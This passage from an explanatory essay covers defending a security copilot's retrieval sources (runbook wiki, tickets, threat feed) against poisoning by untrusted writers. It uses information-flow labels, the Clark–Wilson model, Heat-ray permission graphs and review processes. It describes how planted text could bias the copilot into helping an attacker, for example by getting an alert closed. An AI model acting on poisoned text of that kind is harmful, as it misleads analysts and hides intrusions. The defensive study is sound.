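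Levels can only fall, so if a company applied the rule strictly, most of its material would eventually end up at the lowest level. Researchers call this label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates it in groups of AI agents that share a task. The label in these simulations marks sensitive information instead of untrusted information, but it spreads the same way. In one test, five agents made 20 tool calls, four of which introduced the label. Routing everything through a central agent spread the label to about 5 percentage points more of the calls than an ideal layout did. Giving all the labelled tools to a few agents helped, which suggests using a separate agent to search low-rated sources. No layout reliably stopped the spread, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a safe way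 to remove labels.

The rule can also limit what an agent may do. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a model that reads untrusted data drops to the privileges of the data's source. *LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001), an early working system for Linux, did much the same with ordinary programs. It had two levels, and a high-level program that read a low-level file could no longer change high-level files. LOMAC couldn't distinguish a program that had read something harmless from one that an attacker had taken over, so it demoted both. Stony Brook University describes the resulting problem, known as self-revocation, in which a program loses its privileges partway through a job and fails in ways its developers hadn't prepared for. An agent updating a runbook could likewise open a ticket to check a date and then be unable to save the page.

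### What analysts lose without the low-rated sources

If the company indexed only material at level 2 or above, the copilot would lose the ticket queue, the threat feed and the "Recent incidents" page.

Leaving out the ticket queue is probably the biggest loss. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026), a study of alerts at a large company, explains that sorting alerts depends on how analysts there handled earlier ones, which systems matter most and how much risk the company accepts. A language model can't learn these things from its training. In tests of *STAIR* (2026), a system that plans responses to attacks, the recovery score fell from 0.91 to 0.79 without records of past experience.

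Old tickets help with some incidents more than others. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) reports that 18.8 per cent of cloud incidents had a highly relevant predecessor, while 10.7 per cent had nothing similar in the records. These were cloud failures, and the proportions may be different for attacks.

The company could index only part of each ticket. An outsider writes the description, but an analyst chooses the outcome and writes the closing note. If only staff can change those two fields, the company can rate them separately and index them without the description. A closing note may still quote the outsider, so the analyst has to write it carefully.

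If the copilot did not index the threat feed, analysts would have to read more of it themselves. One practitioner interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) said it was impossible to process all the daily threat intelligence by hand and found summaries by language models very useful. Leaving out older entries matters less. Chen and colleagues note that an address that once required urgent action may need none after the company's firewall starts to block it.

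### Letting text in after a check

In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson published a model that allows less trusted data to become trusted if it passes through an approved procedure. The Clark–Wilson model divides data into *constrained* items, which the organisation has to keep valid, and *unconstrained* items, such as input typed by a user or an attacker. People can change constrained data only through certified programs called transformation procedures. A procedure that takes unconstrained data must turn any input into valid data or reject it.

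The system keeps a list of which users may run which procedure on which data. The person who certifies a procedure can't also run it, and each procedure logs enough detail to reconstruct what happened. A separate check periodically confirms that the constrained data is still valid.

For the copilot, tickets could be the unconstrained data and a collection of incident records the constrained data. When a ticket closes, a program creates a draft record with the affected system, the type of alert, the outcome and the date. An analyst who didn't handle the ticket then adds or approves a short account of what happened. The copilot indexes the approved records but not the tickets.

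The program can fully check some of these fields, for example by rejecting any system that isn't in the company's inventory. It can't check a written account of an incident this way, because a false account may look exactly like a true one. The written account is therefore only as reliable as the person who approves it.

The main drawback is the time that person spends reviewing. If 200 tickets close each week and each takes three minutes to review, the work takes ten hours of an analyst's time. Reviewing only the 20 most instructive tickets would take one hour. Review also delays indexing, which matters most during an attack, when an analyst may need a ticket that arrived that morning. The low-water-mark rule avoids both problems, but the copilot loses everything below the chosen level.

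*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Meta uses to investigate failures in its infrastructure. The system turns past incidents and engineers' expertise into diagnostic procedures. An update to this knowledge is accepted only after a replay, quality checks and approval by its owner. The system identified the exact cause in 45 per cent of scored cases. This shows that a company can run such a process at a large scale and still get useful answers, though it doesn't show how much the checks contributed.

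Another option is to check text before an agent acts on it. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes letting untrusted text drive a consequential action, such as a payment or a change of settings, only if at least two independent trusted parties confirm the detail that matters or the user authorises that specific action. Ten outsiders repeating the same claim don't count as confirmation. This would save a lot of reviewing, but Louck acknowledges that untrusted text can still bias an answer. That may be enough for an attacker to succeed when an analyst relies on the answer to decide whether to close an alert.

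A company could also let low-rated sources raise suspicion but not remove it. The copilot could then use a feed entry as a reason to investigate an address, but not as a reason to ignore it. Chen and colleagues point out that a missed threat is much worse than a false alarm, since it may leave an intruder at work while a false alarm just stays in an analyst's queue. An attacker could still waste analysts' time with false warnings, so the company would need a way to drop contributors who are often wrong.

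### Cutting the wiki's writers from 363 to 20

The company makes three changes to the runbook wiki:

| Change | Writers left |
|---|---|
| None yet | 363, plus anyone with an email address |
| Stop the script from copying ticket text | 363 |
| Limit edit rights to the 12 named editors | 40 |
| Secure the service accounts' credentials | 20 |

The 40 are the 12 editors, five administrators, three service accounts and 20 developers. Five of the developers lose their route through the nested group, but all 20 can still read the credentials. None of the developers is a named editor, and the third change removes them all.

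The company has to replace the credentials to secure them, because any developer may have kept a copy. It also has to move the scripts, because anyone who can edit a script can write through its account. If the five administrators take over the credentials and the scripts, no one new gains write access.

The benefit of each change depends on when the company makes it. After the script stops copying tickets, the other two changes could go either way round:

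| Order | Removed by limiting edit rights | Removed by securing credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Edit rights first | 323 | 20 |
| Credentials first | 328 | 15 |

The five developers in the nested group account for the difference. Each has two routes to the wiki and can write to it until both are closed, so their removal is attributed to whichever change is made second.

Overlap can hide the value of a change. If 100 people can edit a page through either of two groups, removing one group's access still leaves all 100 able to edit it, so a company that tests changes one at a time might reject both. It should also test combinations, and run the search again after each real change. The open script causes a similar problem. If the company left it until last, the "Recent incidents" page would be open to the world throughout, and limiting edit rights would seem to make no difference to that page's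 total.

Removing more people does not always raise the trust level more. Stopping the script raises the lowest page from level 0 to level 2. Limiting edit rights removes 323 people but leaves the wiki at level 2, because the developers are ordinary employees. Securing the credentials then removes only 20 people and raises the wiki to level 3.

Earlier edits stay in place, so somebody should also review the existing pages, starting with "Recent incidents".

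### Heat-ray

A company with millions of permissions might need an algorithm to choose which ones to change, though a wiki with three obvious problems doesn't. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) addresses this problem in a large organisation where intruders could spread from one computer to another. An intruder who controls a computer can use the accounts of people logged in to it. If one of those people administers other computers, the intruder can take those over too, then repeat the process. The researchers call this an identity snowball attack.

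Heat-ray represents the organisation as a graph of computers, accounts and groups, with arrows for logins, group memberships and administrator rights. The test data covered eight and a half days in March 2007 and produced a graph with 351,919 nodes and about 4.5 million arrows.

The system works in rounds:

1. It looks for a small set of arrows whose removal would split the graph into large separate parts, a problem known as sparsest cut. An exact solution would take too long, so Heat-ray samples starting points and counts how many of the shortest paths cross each arrow. An arrow on many paths has a high benefit.
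2. It proposes 900 changes, some for single arrows and some for groups of arrows, such as all of one group's administrator rights.
3. An administrator accepts or rejects proposals. A rejection suggests that the change would cost more than it is worth, perhaps because somebody needs that access for work.
4. A machine-learning method uses those decisions to estimate the cost of removing every other arrow, and the next round takes the new costs into account.

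Before any changes, an intruder could have reached more than 1,000 other computers from any one of 981 of the 1,000 computers chosen at random. The first round of changes reduced the 981 to 453, and ten rounds reduced it to 41, a fall of 96 per cent. Of the 9,000 proposed changes, 1,745 met the researchers' guidelines for changes that wouldn't stop people from working. The ten rounds took less than three hours, although making the changes in practice would take longer.

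Dunagan and colleagues also tried simpler rules. Only 2.4 per cent of the 3,000 largest groups had administrator rights on any computer, so size alone was a poor guide to which groups to restrict. Multiplying a group's size by the number of computers it controlled worked better. That rule found 167 groups to restrict, slightly more than Heat-ray's 160, but left 503 of the 1,000 starting points dangerous. Adding limits on where powerful accounts could log in still left more than 240. Heat-ray did better because it considered each arrow's place in the whole graph.

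These results come from one organisation and from removing arrows in a graph, so they don't measure what real intruders would have done. Still, the comparison with simpler rules is a good reason not to choose changes by group size alone. For a copilot, a small group that controls a connector may need attention before a large group that can't reach any indexed document.

A company protecting a copilot has an easier task in one respect, because it knows which documents it wants to protect. It can look for the smallest set of arrows to remove so that no chain leads from an outsider to a runbook page. This set is called a minimum cut, and a program can find it exactly and quickly. In the wiki example, it contains only the arrow from the tickets to "Recent incidents".

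### Keeping the map current

No published study seems to measure how quickly a map of writers goes out of date. Dunagan and colleagues found that group memberships rarely changed, and suggested running Heat-ray periodically, for example to review the past week's changes. They also warned that their data on administrator rights came from periodic scans, which could miss recent additions and removals. Having the directory report each change as it happens would solve part of this problem.

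Software can change much faster than groups do. *Bian Que* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a search engine with about 100 engineers and dozens of releases a day. If even a few releases at such a company changed what a script copies, a quarterly map would be wrong most of the time.

A single setting can also make a map wrong within minutes, so a company shouldn't rely on the calendar alone. It should update the affected part of the map when:

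- someone connects a new source or widens what a connector copies;
- an administrator changes who can create accounts, a site's privacy setting or the default access to new spaces;
- someone adds a group to another group that can edit an indexed source;
- a script, integration or AI agent gains write access or starts reading from a new place;
- a credential moves, or turns up somewhere it shouldn't be;
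- the company migrates or restores a source, or a vendor changes its permission model, as Atlassian is doing with Confluence.

Some changes will be missing from the map because nobody reports them. Comparing the map with the names in recent edit histories can reveal some of these gaps. Everyone who changed a page last week should be among its effective writers, unless they have since lost access. If another name appears, the map is missing an arrow. The test can't find missing writers who haven't written anything, but it takes little work and can run every day.

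REFINE similarly updates its triage instructions immediately if a sample of automatically closed alerts contains even one missed threat, or if accuracy drops significantly. An author whose access the map of writers doesn't explain should also prompt an immediate search for the missing route, while a growing number of small corrections might justify rebuilding the whole map.

### Does restricting editors make the documentation worse?

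Cutting the wiki from 363 writers to 20 takes edit rights away from 328 employees in the nested group, most of whom presumably meant no harm. One of them may be the only person who knows that a server has moved. If that person can't correct the runbook, the copilot will keep giving the old location, and an analyst may lose time during an attack.

Experience at Meta supports the objection. Ghosh and colleagues argue that a central team can't maintain every procedure, because systems, ownership and diagnostic methods differ between services and keep changing. The people who run each service have to write its procedures. At Kuaishou, the company behind Bian Que, on-call engineers correct the system in ordinary language. A correction takes effect immediately through a short-term memory of recent cases, and a daily process later replaces the wrong permanent entry.

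But in Meta's system, many people can contribute without everyone being able to edit everything, because each piece of knowledge has an owner who approves changes to it. The runbook wiki could work the same way, with the database team responsible for the database pages and the network team for the network pages. This might bring the total back up to 60 or 80 writers, with only a few able to edit any one page.

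People who lose edit rights can still suggest corrections. This works only if somebody handles the suggestions promptly, because employees will soon stop making them if they sit unread for a month. A company that can't spare anyone for this may be better off leaving most pages open to editing.

The company could also keep the wiki open and have the copilot index only the approved version of each page. Employees could fix a mistake on the live page immediately, and the copilot would keep using the last version an owner had approved. That version would sometimes be out of date, so the copilot's answers should link to the live page and give the date of the approved version.

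Neither the Meta nor the Kuaishou study compares open editing with restricted editing, so the best balance is a matter of judgement. Restricting edits is most justified on pages that tell analysts which alerts to close, which addresses to trust or which protections to turn off, because a false sentence there can hide an attack. On a page about who is on call or where a server is, an error is usually easier to notice, and the person most likely to correct it may be outside the security team.
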